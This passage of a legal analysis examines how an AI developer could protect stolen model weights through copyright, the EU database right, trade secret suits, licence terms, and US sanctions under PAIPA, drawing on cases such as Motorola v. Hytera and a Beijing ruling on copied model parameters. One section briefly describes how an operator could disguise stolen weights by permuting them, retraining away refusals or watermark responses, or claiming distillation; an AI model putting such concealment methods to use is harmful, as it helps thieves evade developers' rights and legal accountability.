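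Courts have said more about whether weights contain other people's works. Franceschelli and colleagues describe training as a form of compression. Meta trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which take up more than 200 times as much space as the weights, so the weights cannot hold most of the text intact, but they do hold some of it. The model had memorised Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". When the researchers gave it the first word, it assigned "green" a probability of 0.2, against 0.003 for "red" or "blue", and it assigned each correct word after that more than 0.9.

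*Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes how two courts reached opposite results in November 2025 on whether this makes the model a copy. In a suit by the German music rights society GEMA, a Munich court found that ChatGPT incorporated copies of song lyrics. The High Court in London found that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of photographs from the agency Getty Images. The London judge later gave Getty permission to appeal, and the Munich judgment was also open to appeal. American courts have not decided the question. Lemley and Cooper expect them to find a copy only where the work is easy to extract.

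Neither case was about who owns the weights. Under the Munich reasoning, however, if a weights file contains song lyrics, the owners of those lyrics could sue anyone who copies the file in Germany, including a hostile operator, while the developer might have no copyright of its own to enforce. A developer could try to gain a similar claim by making its model memorise a text whose copyright it owns. Henderson and Lemley think developers are unlikely to argue this in court, because copyright owners are using the same theory against them.

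### The European database right

A 1996 European Union directive creates another right that binds people who have no contract with the owner. For 15 years, the maker of a database can stop others from extracting or reusing all or a substantial part of it. The database doesn't have to be creative, but the maker must have invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting its contents. Franceschelli and colleagues think this right could arguably cover weights, because they are a collection of numbers that a user can retrieve one by one. The right would then protect the money a developer spent, which is what the developer most wants to protect.

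Model weights are hard to fit within the law's definition of a database, which requires the contents to be independent. The EU's Court of Justice has taken this to mean that the contents can be separated from one another without affecting their informative value. A phone number still reaches the same person when taken out of a directory, but a weight's effect depends on all the other weights in the model.

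The investment must also go into collecting existing data rather than creating new data, as the same court held in *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004). Training creates the weights, so most of the developer's spending would seem not to count. The developer could use the compression theory to argue that training collects information already present in the text, but it would then come close to admitting that it had copied the text.

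Finally, the right belongs only to makers based in the EU or in countries with which the EU has an agreement. Many of LLaMA's creators worked at Meta's Paris laboratory, so a French subsidiary might have claimed to be the maker if it had taken on the financial risk. A US developer that trains its models in the US has no such claim. I don't expect this right to help the developer in the running example much.

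### When a leak ends secrecy

Trade secret law is the best fit for stolen weights that remain secret, but a leak damages this protection more than any of the owner's other rights. Giving a model to selected researchers does not end secrecy if they must keep it to themselves. A court would still ask whether Meta had taken reasonable measures to keep the weights secret, and a defendant could quote the senators on how weak those measures were. A developer that never lets its weights leave its own servers is in a much better position.

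A secret can survive being posted online if the posting is so obscure or brief that the people who could profit from the secret never learn it, a California appeals court said in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004). The case concerned a program that unlocked DVDs and revealed secrets of their encryption. Hundreds of websites had carried the program before the owners sued, so the court overturned an order that barred Andrew Bunner, who had republished it, from posting it again.

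On that test LLaMA's weights probably stopped being a secret within days. The people who could make use of them were AI researchers and programmers, and the link spread among them very quickly. Someone who downloaded the files in the first hours, knowing that Meta had not approved it, may have acquired a trade secret improperly. Someone who downloaded them in April probably did not, even if they knew all about the leak. Knowledge of a leak creates liability only while there is still a secret to misappropriate. (Export law has its own test of whether a leaked file counts as published.)

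The federal appeals court in Washington held in *Underwater Storage v. United States Rubber* (1966) that disclosure of a secret should not protect the person who misappropriated it, even though the rest of the world may then be free to copy it. Many states also let a judge keep an injunction in force for a while after the secret has become public, to remove the head start that the wrongdoer gained. Meta could therefore still have sued the leaker if it had known who that was. The court in *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), one of the early internet cases on trade secrets, recognised that an anonymous or penniless person can destroy a valuable secret and leave the owner with nobody worth suing.

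A hostile operator can use this to harm the developer further. Suppose the institute in the running example puts the stolen weights on BitTorrent. The institute would still be liable for the theft, at least in principle, and the cloud company would still be liable if it knew where its copy came from. But any other cloud company could then download the same files and rent out the model, and the developer would have no good trade secret claim against that company. The institute would lose its exclusive access to the model, but it may be willing to accept that.

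The developer still keeps the secrets that the weights do not reveal, such as the training program, the exact mixture of data and the experiments that failed. If it later trains a better model, it can keep that model secret too.

### Licence terms and people who never agreed

Meta's licence bound the researchers who accepted it. If one of them posted the files, that was presumably a breach, though Meta would have struggled to show what it had lost on a model it gave away. The people who downloaded the torrent had not agreed to any terms. As Henderson and Lemley point out, a developer's terms bind only people who have dealt with the developer. Many later copies of open models also circulate with the terms altered or missing.

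Software licences seem to work differently because they usually rest on copyright. Someone who copies a copyrighted program without accepting its licence has no permission to do so, and the owner can sue for infringement. If copyright doesn't protect weights, a stranger needs no permission to copy them, and the licence is only a contract with whoever signed it.

Even a claim under that contract may fail, because federal copyright law overrides, or *preempts*, state-law claims equivalent to copyright claims, including those over material that copyright leaves free. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), a website that transcribed song lyrics sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of use. The website did not own the lyrics, and the federal appeals court in New York held that copyright law preempted the claim. A developer that sued to enforce a contractual ban on copying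 uncopyrightable weights would face the same objection in that court.

Other courts follow *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), which held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that a contract binds only those who made it, whereas copyright binds everyone. He said that the licence in the box would not affect someone who found a copy of the software in the street. The decision is the most favourable to licence terms, but its reasoning also means that they do not bind a stranger with a leaked file.

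A developer has a better claim against somebody who persuades a licensee to hand over the weights, because inducing a breach of contract can itself be a wrong. However, in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), where the social network X tried to stop a company from copying public posts, a California judge held that copyright law preempted both the inducement claim and the contract claim. Secretly paying a researcher to leak a file is much worse than copying public web pages, so I doubt the same judge would have dismissed a claim against the buyer.

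### Llama in a Chinese military paper

The most prominent use of Llama against Meta's wishes became public in November 2024, when Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported on a paper from that June by six Chinese researchers. Two of the researchers' three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers had adapted a 13-billion-parameter Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and informing operational decisions.

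It is unclear how good ChatBIT was. The researchers wrote that it outperformed some models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not say how they measured this or whether anyone had put it into service. They used only 100,000 military dialogue records, which a Meta vice president called "a drop in the ocean". Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, wrote more favorably that it appeared successful in demonstrations of intelligence analysis and mission support.

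The model was probably one that Meta had released openly, not the leaked one. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 13B, and anyone could download Llama 2. But they also date the model to February 2023, when Meta had announced only the original LLaMA, which also came in a 13-billion-weight size. OODA Loop's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* summarises another version of their story, which mentions only "an earlier Llama 13B". If it was the original model, the researchers most likely got it from the leak, since Meta is unlikely to have approved their application.

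Meta replied that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The Llama 2 terms forbid military uses and espionage, and anyone who downloads the model from Meta's page must first accept them. A researcher who did so made a contract, and Meta can end the licence if the researcher breaches it. The Llama 3 licence also requires users to delete the files when the licence ends, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. But a researcher who got Llama 2 from someone else's copy may never have accepted the terms. Even with a contract, Meta would have had to sue a Chinese military body that could claim state immunity, and then enforce the judgment in China. No lawsuit followed. A Meta spokesperson called the use of one outdated open model "irrelevant" compared with China's own spending on AI, Pakistan Today reported.

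Three days after the story appeared, Meta announced that US national security agencies would use Llama. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Llama's licence prohibited military use. The two are legally consistent, because a company can waive its own terms for whomever it likes. But this means the ban reflected Meta's choice of customers, and a government that wants to keep a model from a foreign army needs a rule of its own.

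The terms have more effect on people who care about staying within the law. A company with lawyers will usually avoid a model whose licence forbids its business, and websites remove files when they receive a notice. Even a project with little sympathy for Meta may comply. According to Techyon's *Meta Legal Notice Spurs Heretic Project's Recantation of Llama Model Derivatives*, which only summarises a forum post, a project called Heretic took down its modified Llama models after a legal notice. Meta has since relied less on such terms. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that it released a newer open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, under the standard Apache 2.0 licence, which does not ban military use.

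## Suing the company that uses the copy: Motorola v. Hytera and a Beijing ruling on model parameters

Licence terms bind only those who agree to them, but trade secret law also applies to others while the weights remain secret. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an owner can sue anyone who misappropriates the weights, including a company that had someone else steal them. Motorola brought such a case against Hytera over two-way radios, and it took years to collect even part of the money it was owed.

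### Motorola's code in Hytera's radios

Motorola and its Chinese competitor Hytera both make digital radios for police forces and other professional users. By 2006 Hytera was struggling to match Motorola's radios. The next year its chief executive approached a Motorola engineer in Malaysia and offered him shares later worth about $2.5 million, according to *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (2024), a decision of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois. The engineer helped recruit two colleagues, who downloaded more than 10,000 technical documents and brought them to Hytera. One was secretly on Hytera's payroll while still working for Motorola and looked for documents Hytera had asked for.

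The stolen files included source code, and Hytera put parts of it directly into radios it sold worldwide. Its engineers sometimes altered the code to hide its origin, but they missed some of Motorola's small coding errors, which appeared in the same places in Hytera's code.

Motorola sued Hytera in 2017, and in 2020 a jury awarded Motorola $764.6 million. The trial judge cut this to $543.7 million, partly because the jury had counted both Hytera's profits and the research costs Hytera had saved. On appeal, Hytera admitted the theft and disputed only the damages.

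| Part of the award | Trial judge | After the 2024 appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Hytera's profits from the trade secrets | $135.8 million | Upheld |
| Punitive damages for the trade secrets | $271.6 million | Upheld |
| Hytera's profits from copyright infringement | $136.3 million | To be recalculated, perhaps at about a tenth |

The Act lets an owner claim either the wrongdoer's profits or its own losses plus any benefit to the wrongdoer not already counted in those losses, if that total is higher. For Motorola, the second method gave $159.8 million, made up of $86.2 million in lost profits and $73.6 million in research costs that Hytera had avoided. Avoided costs would probably be the larger item for a stolen AI model, because training one is expensive. They are also harder for a defendant to reduce. Hytera said that some of its profits came from its own work, such as a colour screen and a better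 dealer network, and a cloud company could say the same about its chips, but this argument does not reduce the research costs it avoided.

However, the federal appeals court in New York allows a claim for avoided costs only if the theft harmed the owner beyond its lost sales. One factor it considers is whether anyone can stop the defendant from profiting further. A developer whose weights are on a hostile operator's servers can make a strong case that no one can.

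### Sales outside the United States

US statutes normally apply only within the country unless Congress clearly says otherwise. The 2016 Act's civil claims provision does not mention foreign conduct, but Congress put it in the same chapter of the federal code as the criminal Economic Espionage Act. That Act's rule on conduct abroad requires only "an act in furtherance of the offense" in the United States. The Seventh Circuit, apparently the first federal appeals court to decide the question, held that this rule applies to civil claims too.

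Hytera had advertised its radios at American trade shows. The judges treated this marketing as a "use" of the secrets, and so as misappropriation in itself. A lesser act would also have been enough if it had helped the scheme while the scheme was still under way. Because of the marketing, Motorola could recover Hytera's profits on every sale worldwide that the theft had made possible, without connecting each sale to a trade show.

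Copyright law gave Motorola much less, because it covers foreign sales only if a completed infringement in the United States led to them. Motorola kept its code on a main server in Illinois and identical copies on servers in Malaysia, China and elsewhere. Its expert could not say which server the engineers had used, so Motorola lost its copyright claim to the foreign profits. A developer that runs its model in data centres on several continents could have the same problem, so it should keep logs that show which copy a thief took.

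Some specialists think the court went too far on trade secrets. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *More Thoughts on the Seventh Circuit’s Motorola Decision* (2024) calls the ruling inconsistent with the Supreme Court's concerns about applying American law abroad, and says the judges borrowed a rule from the criminal statute with surprising ease. In October 2024, the appeals court refused to rehear the case, according to the law firm Maslon's *Court Ruling Extends Reach of the DTSA* (2024). The trade secret award still stands, but appeals courts elsewhere in the country do not have to follow the decision.

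### What Motorola collected

Hytera kept selling the radios after the verdict. In December 2020 the trial judge refused to ban them and instead ordered Hytera to pay a royalty, which the court later set at all of Hytera's profits on the radios from July 2019. Hytera made its first royalty payment only after the court held it in contempt in August 2023, according to Motorola's press release on Business Wire.

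Meanwhile Hytera had redesigned its radios and sued in Shenzhen over whether the new ones still used Motorola's technology. It kept the case secret for a long time. The American judge ordered Hytera not to pursue the lawsuit. When Hytera disobeyed, she held the company in contempt on 2 April 2024, banned it from selling two-way radios anywhere in the world and fined it $1 million a day. The appeals court suspended the ban about two weeks later.

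In September 2025 the trial court found that the redesigned radios still used the stolen secrets and ordered Hytera to pay more than $70 million in royalties and interest, as Motorola Solutions (2025) announced. Hytera appealed. Law360's *7th Circ. Questions Contempt On Hytera Radio Redesign* reports that the appeals judges seemed unsure at a hearing whether Motorola was entitled to the money.

By July 2026, nine years after Motorola sued, Hytera had paid $232 million towards the judgment and another $61 million in royalties, according to Motorola Solutions (2026). The original judgment came to $631.6 million with interest, costs and legal fees. Hytera paid $217 million of the $232 million in 2025 and the first half of 2026. It had pleaded guilty in January 2025 to conspiring to steal the secrets, and in March 2026 the criminal court made paying $100 million a year a condition of its probation.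 The criminal case probably did more than the contempt orders to get Motorola its money.

An operator with no foreign business can ignore the court, but these pressures work on a company that wants to keep selling abroad. Huawei, for example, sent lawyers to defend it at a trial in Brooklyn, where a jury convicted it in November 2026 of conspiring to steal trade secrets (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*).

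### The Beijing ruling on a copied model

Motorola's case was about source code, but a Chinese court has ruled on a copied AI model. Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, has a model that turns photos of people into comic-style pictures. The company Yiruike offered a similar effect in its camera app, B612. On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a judgment against Yiruike, according to the National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025).

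The court found that Yiruike had built the architecture and parameters of Douyin's model into its own app, according to MLex's *ByteDance's Douyin wins appeal to safeguard its AI model via competition law* (2025). Separate training runs do not produce the same parameters, so a match is much stronger evidence of copying than similar pictures are. Similar pictures alone would not prove copying, because two companies can train separate models to draw in the same style. Photo effects often run on the user's phone, and an engineer can then extract the model from the app for comparison.

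The judges rejected copyright protection but held that a model's structure and parameters "constitute competitive interests protected under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law", as quoted in China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025). They relied on Article 2 of that law, which places a general duty on businesses to compete fairly and in good faith. Under Article 2, a court can consider whether a competitor unfairly took the benefit of another company's investment without deciding who, if anyone, is the author of the parameters.

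Article 2 does not require secrecy, so a claim under it might survive a leak that ends trade secret protection. But it governs competition between businesses, so it is a poor fit for a military institute that uses a model for its own work. Its broad wording also leaves judges a lot of discretion, and Chinese court decisions do not generally bind other courts. The ruling may still be influential, as an article on the legal news site Mondaq lists a case with matching facts among eight "typical cases" in Chinese unfair competition law.

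### Proving that a hidden model is a copy

If a hostile operator keeps the weights on its own servers, the developer has no file to examine. Tishler discusses this problem in an article for her law firm, Beck Reed Riden, using xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI as an example. xAI alleged that former employees had taken its source code. A judge dismissed the claims because xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the theft or received the files. If the case had continued, xAI would have had to show that the code affected OpenAI's models, which Tishler thinks may be impossible without access to OpenAI's internal systems.

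Stolen weights should be easier to trace than stolen code or training methods, because the developer only has to show that the operator is running the same model. If a court can make the operator hand over its weights file, experts can compare the numbers directly. Even if the operator has retrained the model to stop refusing requests, most weights will usually have changed only slightly. An operator could disguise the file by reordering the columns in one table of weights and the rows of the next to match, which leaves the model's answers the same. Experts could undo this by working out which columns correspond.

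Without the file, the developer has to test the model from outside, as a customer would. Shared mistakes are useful evidence here too. Tishler cites *Autodesk v. ZWCAD* (2015), where a judge let a trade secret claim proceed because the two companies' products had the same odd bugs. A developer can also prepare for theft by training its model to give a strange answer to a secret phrase.

A more precise test is possible if the service reveals the model's scores for every possible next token. In the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, the last step multiplies a list of 8,192 numbers by a fixed table to produce 32,000 scores, so the scores for any prompt must be a weighted sum of the table's 8,192 columns. A separately trained model has a different table, and its scores would almost certainly not be a weighted sum of Llama 2's columns. But commercial services rarely reveal all the scores, and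 an operator hiding a copy could return only text.

A model's answers alone are weaker evidence. The operator can retrain the model to remove its odd habits or filter out the secret phrase. A model distilled from the developer's model may also share those habits, so an operator accused of theft could say it had only used distillation.

Courts sometimes infer copying from the speed of a rival's progress. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a new company demonstrated advanced self-driving technology ten weeks after an employee left WeRide. WeRide's expert said the company could not have developed it independently in that time, and the judge granted a preliminary injunction. A military institute that had never trained a large model and suddenly had an excellent one would look suspicious for the same reason. But Tishler warns that AI companies release new capabilities so often that it is hard to tell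 theft from ordinary research.

She advises owners to demand early that the defendant preserve its records. Hytera deleted stolen documents and presented fabricated evidence of its research costs. A judge can respond by telling the jury to assume the missing evidence was damaging, but a defendant that never intends to pay has little reason to care.

### When the defendant is a state

Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, foreign states and their agencies are immune from lawsuits in American courts unless an exception applies. The exception for commercial activity covers claims based on:

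- business that the state carries on in the United States
- an act in the United States connected with its business elsewhere
- an act abroad connected with its business abroad, if the act has a direct effect in the United States.

Whether a state's activity is commercial depends on the kind of activity, not its purpose. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Argentina acted commercially when it issued bonds, even though it did so to manage a currency crisis, because private companies also issue bonds.

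Spying does not fit this exception. Elliott Broidy, a Republican fundraiser, sued Qatar, alleging that it had hacked his computers and misappropriated trade secrets, but in 2020 the Ninth Circuit held that Qatar was immune. A separate exception covers some wrongs that cause injury or property loss in the United States, but the D.C. Circuit requires the entire wrong to occur there. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), it rejected a claim by a man in Maryland who said Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware, because the operation was planned and run from abroad.

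Private companies that work for governments do not share this immunity. WhatsApp sued the Israeli spyware company NSO Group in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 users. NSO claimed immunity because its customers were foreign governments. The appeals court for California rejected this in 2021, holding that a private company is not a foreign state under the Act, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $167 million in punitive damages. The judge later cut this to about $4 million and ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp.

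A plaintiff who wins against a state may still not get paid. In a case like this, American courts can generally seize a state's property only if it is in the United States and the state uses it for the business that led to the claim. Military property has further protection. The Act also bars punitive damages against the state itself, which would have halved the trial judge's award to Motorola if Hytera had been a state.

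### The institute and the cloud company

In the running example, American courts would probably treat the military institute as part of the state, so a claim over the theft, or over the institute's own military use of the model, would most likely fail. The developer should instead base its claim on the institute's rental of the model to customers, which is a commercial activity. Trade secret law allows this because it treats using a secret as a separate wrong from acquiring it. The developer would still have to show a direct effect in the United States, perhaps by naming American customers who had switched to the cheaper copy.

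If the institute did not appear in court, the developer could win by default, but only with evidence that satisfied the judge. It could then try to seize any rental payments held in American banks. A court in the institute's own country is unlikely to help.

The cloud company is a much better defendant. If it is private, it has no state immunity, and even a state-owned company would be engaging in commerce by renting out the model. To sue in the United States, the developer must show that the company has sufficient connections there. Advertising the model to American customers would help show this, and might also count as the "act in furtherance" that lets the developer claim profits made elsewhere. The original theft from American servers would help less, because the company would argue that it joined only after the theft.

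If the company has no American business, the developer can sue where the company operates. World Trade Organization rules require member countries to protect trade secrets, including against third parties who knew, or were grossly negligent in not knowing, that the information had been obtained dishonestly. A local court can order the company to preserve the file so that an independent expert can compare it with the original under confidentiality rules. The comparison could give the developer the proof it cannot get from the institute. The court can then order the company to delete the file.

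## Sanctions on those who buy or fund stolen technology: Operation Zero, MiraclePlus and the distillation bills

A developer that sues over stolen weights needs a defendant within a court's reach. *The Trump Administration Targets Trade Secret Theft*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, says that civil lawsuits do little to prevent or punish theft by foreign actors, and advises American victims to consider taking their cases to the US government. The government can impose sanctions without a trial, even on a company that has never done business in the United States. Blocking sanctions, the strictest kind, freeze the target's property there and forbid Americans to deal with the target.

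The *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (PAIPA) provides for sanctions over significant thefts of American trade secrets. It took effect on 5 January 2023, but the U.S. government first used it three years later, against a Russian broker of hacking tools. In October 2026, the government used it again, against a start-up founded by the former Google engineer Linwei Ding and against the start-up's investors. Neither case involved model weights, but the cases show that companies can be sanctioned for buying or funding stolen technology.

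### Eight stolen exploits

Peter Williams, an Australian, ran Trenchant, which makes hacking tools for governments and is a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris. From 2022 to 2025 he stole eight zero-day exploits from his employer. A zero-day exploit is code or a technique that uses a software flaw nobody has patched yet to get into a device. The contractor had made these tools only for the US government and selected allies, according to the Treasury statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*.

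Williams copied the tools from the company's secure network onto a portable hard drive and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian company, for about $1.3 million in cryptocurrency. Operation Zero advertises that it resells exploits, and its customers include the Russian government, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026).

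In October 2025 Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets, the same crime a jury later convicted Ding of. Prosecutors put the contractor's loss at $35 million. In February 2026 a federal judge in Washington sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison, more than seven times Ding's sentence. His case is probably the better guide to what a thief of model weights would face, because he sold finished tools that the buyer could use immediately.

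Prosecutors treated tools for breaking into other people's devices as ordinary trade secrets and needed no special law on weapons. An exploit fits the definition of a trade secret well because its value depends on secrecy, since a software maker that learns of the flaw will patch it. A model's dangerous abilities should therefore not prevent trade secret law from protecting its weights.

Because exploits depend on secrecy, the contractor or the government can respond to a theft by telling the software makers about the flaws, and the stolen tools then stop working on updated devices. An AI developer has no such remedy, because no patch can disable a stolen model.

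### The State Department and the Treasury

On 24 February 2026 two departments imposed sanctions on Operation Zero under different laws. The State Department used PAIPA, which gives the power to impose sanctions to the president. President Biden had delegated that power to the Secretary of State in the White House's *Memorandum on Delegation of Functions and Authorities* (2024). King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) lists the three parties the State Department designated: Sergey Zelenyuk, a Russian national; his company Matrix LLC, which trades as Operation Zero; and an affiliated company in the United Arab Emirates.

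The Treasury acted under Executive Order 13694, which President Obama signed in 2015 to punish serious cyberattacks. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* (2026) describes the Treasury and State Department actions as coordinated. The Treasury had the longer list, blocking the property of Zelenyuk, Matrix and five associated people and companies, some of whom the State Department did not list.

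The executive order's trade-secret clause would suit stolen weights. It covers anyone outside the United States who knowingly receives or uses secrets taken by cyber means, if they do so for commercial advantage or are a commercial entity, and if the theft is a significant threat to the country. PAIPA has a similar threat test but applies however the thief took the secret, so an employee who walks out with a drive full of weights falls under it whether or not the theft counts as "cyber-enabled".

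The order also lets the Treasury block anyone who materially supports a party it has already blocked. If the Treasury blocked the property of the hostile operator in the running example, it could warn the cloud company that its property would be blocked next.

### Ding's company and its investors

On 19 October 2026 the State Department used PAIPA to sanction five Chinese entities connected to Ding. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) gives the grounds for each. Zhisuan, Ding's own company, had knowingly engaged in or benefited from the theft. MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm and start-up incubator, had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. The department listed the other three only because of their ties to MiraclePlus. Two are funds that MiraclePlus manages, and the third is a company that one of those funds owns.

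The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes the terms in *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), which shows that the MiraclePlus funds, at least, are under full blocking sanctions. Americans may not deal with the funds except to import goods. The entries also ban large loans, foreign exchange, bank transfers and significant investments. Most of these bans add little, since someone who may not deal with a fund may not lend to it either. They are included because PAIPA requires the president to choose at least five measures from a list of twelve when the target is a company, and each entry contains exactly five.

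Businesses have until 19 January 2027 to wind down their dealings with MiraclePlus and its related entities, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026). This wind-down period does not cover Zhisuan. An incubator holds shares in many young companies, so its American co-investors and advisers need time to determine which dealings are still allowed. A start-up in which MiraclePlus has a small stake is not itself blocked, because OFAC extends a block only to companies at least half owned by blocked parties.

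China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said Chinese progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The ministry promised "necessary measures" but did not specify any.

| | Operation Zero, February 2026 | Zhisuan and MiraclePlus, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
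| What the thief took | Eight exploits ready for use | Thousands of pages on AI chips and data centres |
| Main targets | The broker that bought them, and its owner | The thief's own company, and its investor |
| Link to a foreign government | The Russian government is among the broker's customers | The trial judge found too little evidence that Ding meant to help China's government |
| Legal basis | PAIPA and Executive Order 13694 | PAIPA |
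| Main effect | Blocked property | Blocked property |

The October sanctions extend PAIPA considerably further. They came two months after the judge acquitted Ding of economic espionage, and ABC News reports that the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal. The acquittal did not prevent the sanctions because PAIPA does not require any benefit to a foreign government. The State Department also did not have to show that Zhisuan had built anything from Google's documents. Its case against MiraclePlus consisted of an investment, which EconoTimes points out does not establish that MiraclePlus itself took any of Google's material.

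### What PAIPA requires

Under the text that FindLaw reproduces, the government can sanction a foreign person over a theft of trade secrets if its case has four elements:

- **Significant theft.** Somebody stole an American person's or company's trade secrets on or after 5 January 2023, and the theft was significant.
- **Involvement or benefit.** The foreign person took part in the theft or benefited from it.
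- **Knowledge.** The person did so knowingly. PAIPA defines this to include a person who should have known.
- **Threat.** The theft has materially contributed to a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability, or is reasonably likely to cause one.

The date matters in both cases because Ding began copying Google's files in May 2022 and Williams also began that year, so only their later thefts count. Zhisuan did not exist until 2023, after Ding had done most of his copying, so it is easier to argue that the company benefited from the theft, perhaps by using it to raise money, than that it took part.

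PAIPA also covers anyone who gives "significant financial, material, or technological support" to such a theft, or supplies goods or services in support of it. This clause doesn't repeat the word "knowingly". Read literally, it would let the government sanction an investor that had no idea where a start-up's technology came from. The government may well have had evidence that MiraclePlus knew more, since Ding told the incubator about his experience with Google's internal systems. But start-up founders often mention previous employers, and investors cannot easily tell whether a founder is drawing on legitimate experience or stolen documents.

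The word "such" raises another difficulty, because MiraclePlus funded a company that Ding set up after most of the copying, and money that arrives after a theft does not obviously support it. The State Department seems to read "theft" to include the later effort to exploit what was stolen. Steptoe's lawyers consider it an open question how broadly the government will read PAIPA, but the October designations suggest a broad reading.

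The government can impose these sanctions without a court first reviewing the evidence. A blocked company can ask OFAC to remove it from the list or sue the government, but judges defer heavily to the executive on national security, and the evidence may be classified. For a developer, the advantage of sanctions is that they are faster than a lawsuit. Motorola sued Hytera in 2017 and was still collecting in 2026, whereas the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan nine months after the verdict against its founder. But a mistaken designation can ruin a company before a court examines the evidence.

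### Sanctions on the institute and its cloud host

The military institute in the running example easily meets the PAIPA tests if the government can show that its model is a copy of the stolen one. The weights were a trade secret when the thief took them, the institute knew where they came from, and a foreign army's use of a leading American model is a plausible threat to national security. State immunity does not help the institute, because it protects states in court and the government can impose sanctions without going to court. In December 2016, for example, President Obama blocked the property of two Russian intelligence agencies, the GRU and the FSB, under an amended version of Executive Order 13694.

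Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* presents the Operation Zero designations as a sign that US authorities no longer treat such thefts only as private commercial disputes. But sanctions may not matter to the institute, which probably owns nothing in the United States. Blocking its property would not delete its files, and it could keep running the model on hardware it already has.

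The cloud company has more to lose from sanctions. Most dollar payments pass through American banks, which must freeze any money in which a blocked party has an interest. Foreign banks also tend to drop blocked customers to protect their own access to dollars. Operation Zero's affiliate in the United Arab Emirates shows that a company in a third country can be put on the list, and MiraclePlus shows that it need not have taken part in the theft.

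The government could argue that a cloud company that runs the stolen model on its own chips provides "technological support", or services that exploit the theft. To argue instead that the company benefited from the theft, the government must show that the company knew or should have known about it. In both cases a letter from the developer with evidence attached would help, as it would in a criminal prosecution or a civil suit. The company could then escape the threat of sanctions by deleting its copy, and a quiet warning from the Treasury might get the copy deleted faster than a court order.

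Sanctions would also expose American customers to greater legal risk. They risk little under the Economic Espionage Act by renting the model. Once the institute is on the blocked list, an American who pays for access can face a civil penalty even without knowing that the model belongs to the institute. A deliberate violation is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

PAIPA may still apply after a leak has ended trade secret protection. It covers companies that knowingly benefited from a significant theft of trade secrets, and the weights were secret when they were stolen. It therefore seems to cover a foreign company that builds a business on the leaked file knowing it was stolen. The government has not used PAIPA this way, and it would have to decide which of thousands of users to pursue.

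### Whether weights are informational materials

Blocking sanctions have an exception for information, and it might cover model weights. PAIPA's blocking power comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the law behind most American sanctions. The Berman Amendment, which Congress added to IEEPA in 1988, bars the president from using the act to regulate or ban, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials".

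The amendment's examples include publications, films, photographs and artworks. In 1994 Congress broadened it by adding CD-ROMs to the examples and applying it "regardless of format or medium of transmission". Congress wanted Americans to be able to buy a Cuban newspaper or an Iranian film without asking the Treasury for permission.

A weights file is information in the ordinary sense of the word. The amendment's examples are not exhaustive, and Congress deliberately made the format irrelevant. A court could also note that anyone can read a weights file, study it or print extracts from it in a journal. An American who downloaded weights at no charge from a blocked institute's website would have a serious argument that the president could not forbid the download under IEEPA.

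The government would answer that the examples are all works that people read, watch or listen to, whereas people run weights to get work done. A blueprint for a centrifuge is also information, and Congress presumably did not mean to exempt everything that can be stored on a CD-ROM. It kept certain export controls, including some meant to stop the spread of weapons.

OFAC reads the exemption narrowly. Under its rules, the material must already exist in finished form when the parties make their deal, and an American may not help a blocked party alter or improve it. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer who had sold software to Iranian companies, and accepted OFAC's distinction between finished works and material made for a particular customer.

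Two 2020 rulings about TikTok help the downloader more. President Trump had used IEEPA against the Chinese-owned app, and the government argued it was only restricting business transactions. Federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the restrictions, partly because users exchange videos and other informational materials on TikTok, and a ban would indirectly stop that exchange.

These decisions suggest that the exemption is more likely to cover a free download of a stolen model's finished weights than rented access to the model. A customer who rents access pays a blocked party for computing, and the model's answers do not exist at the time of the deal. The customer could argue that the answers are text, but OFAC would probably treat the access as a service. The institute in the running example could therefore lose its American customers through sanctions and still reach American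 users by giving the model away.

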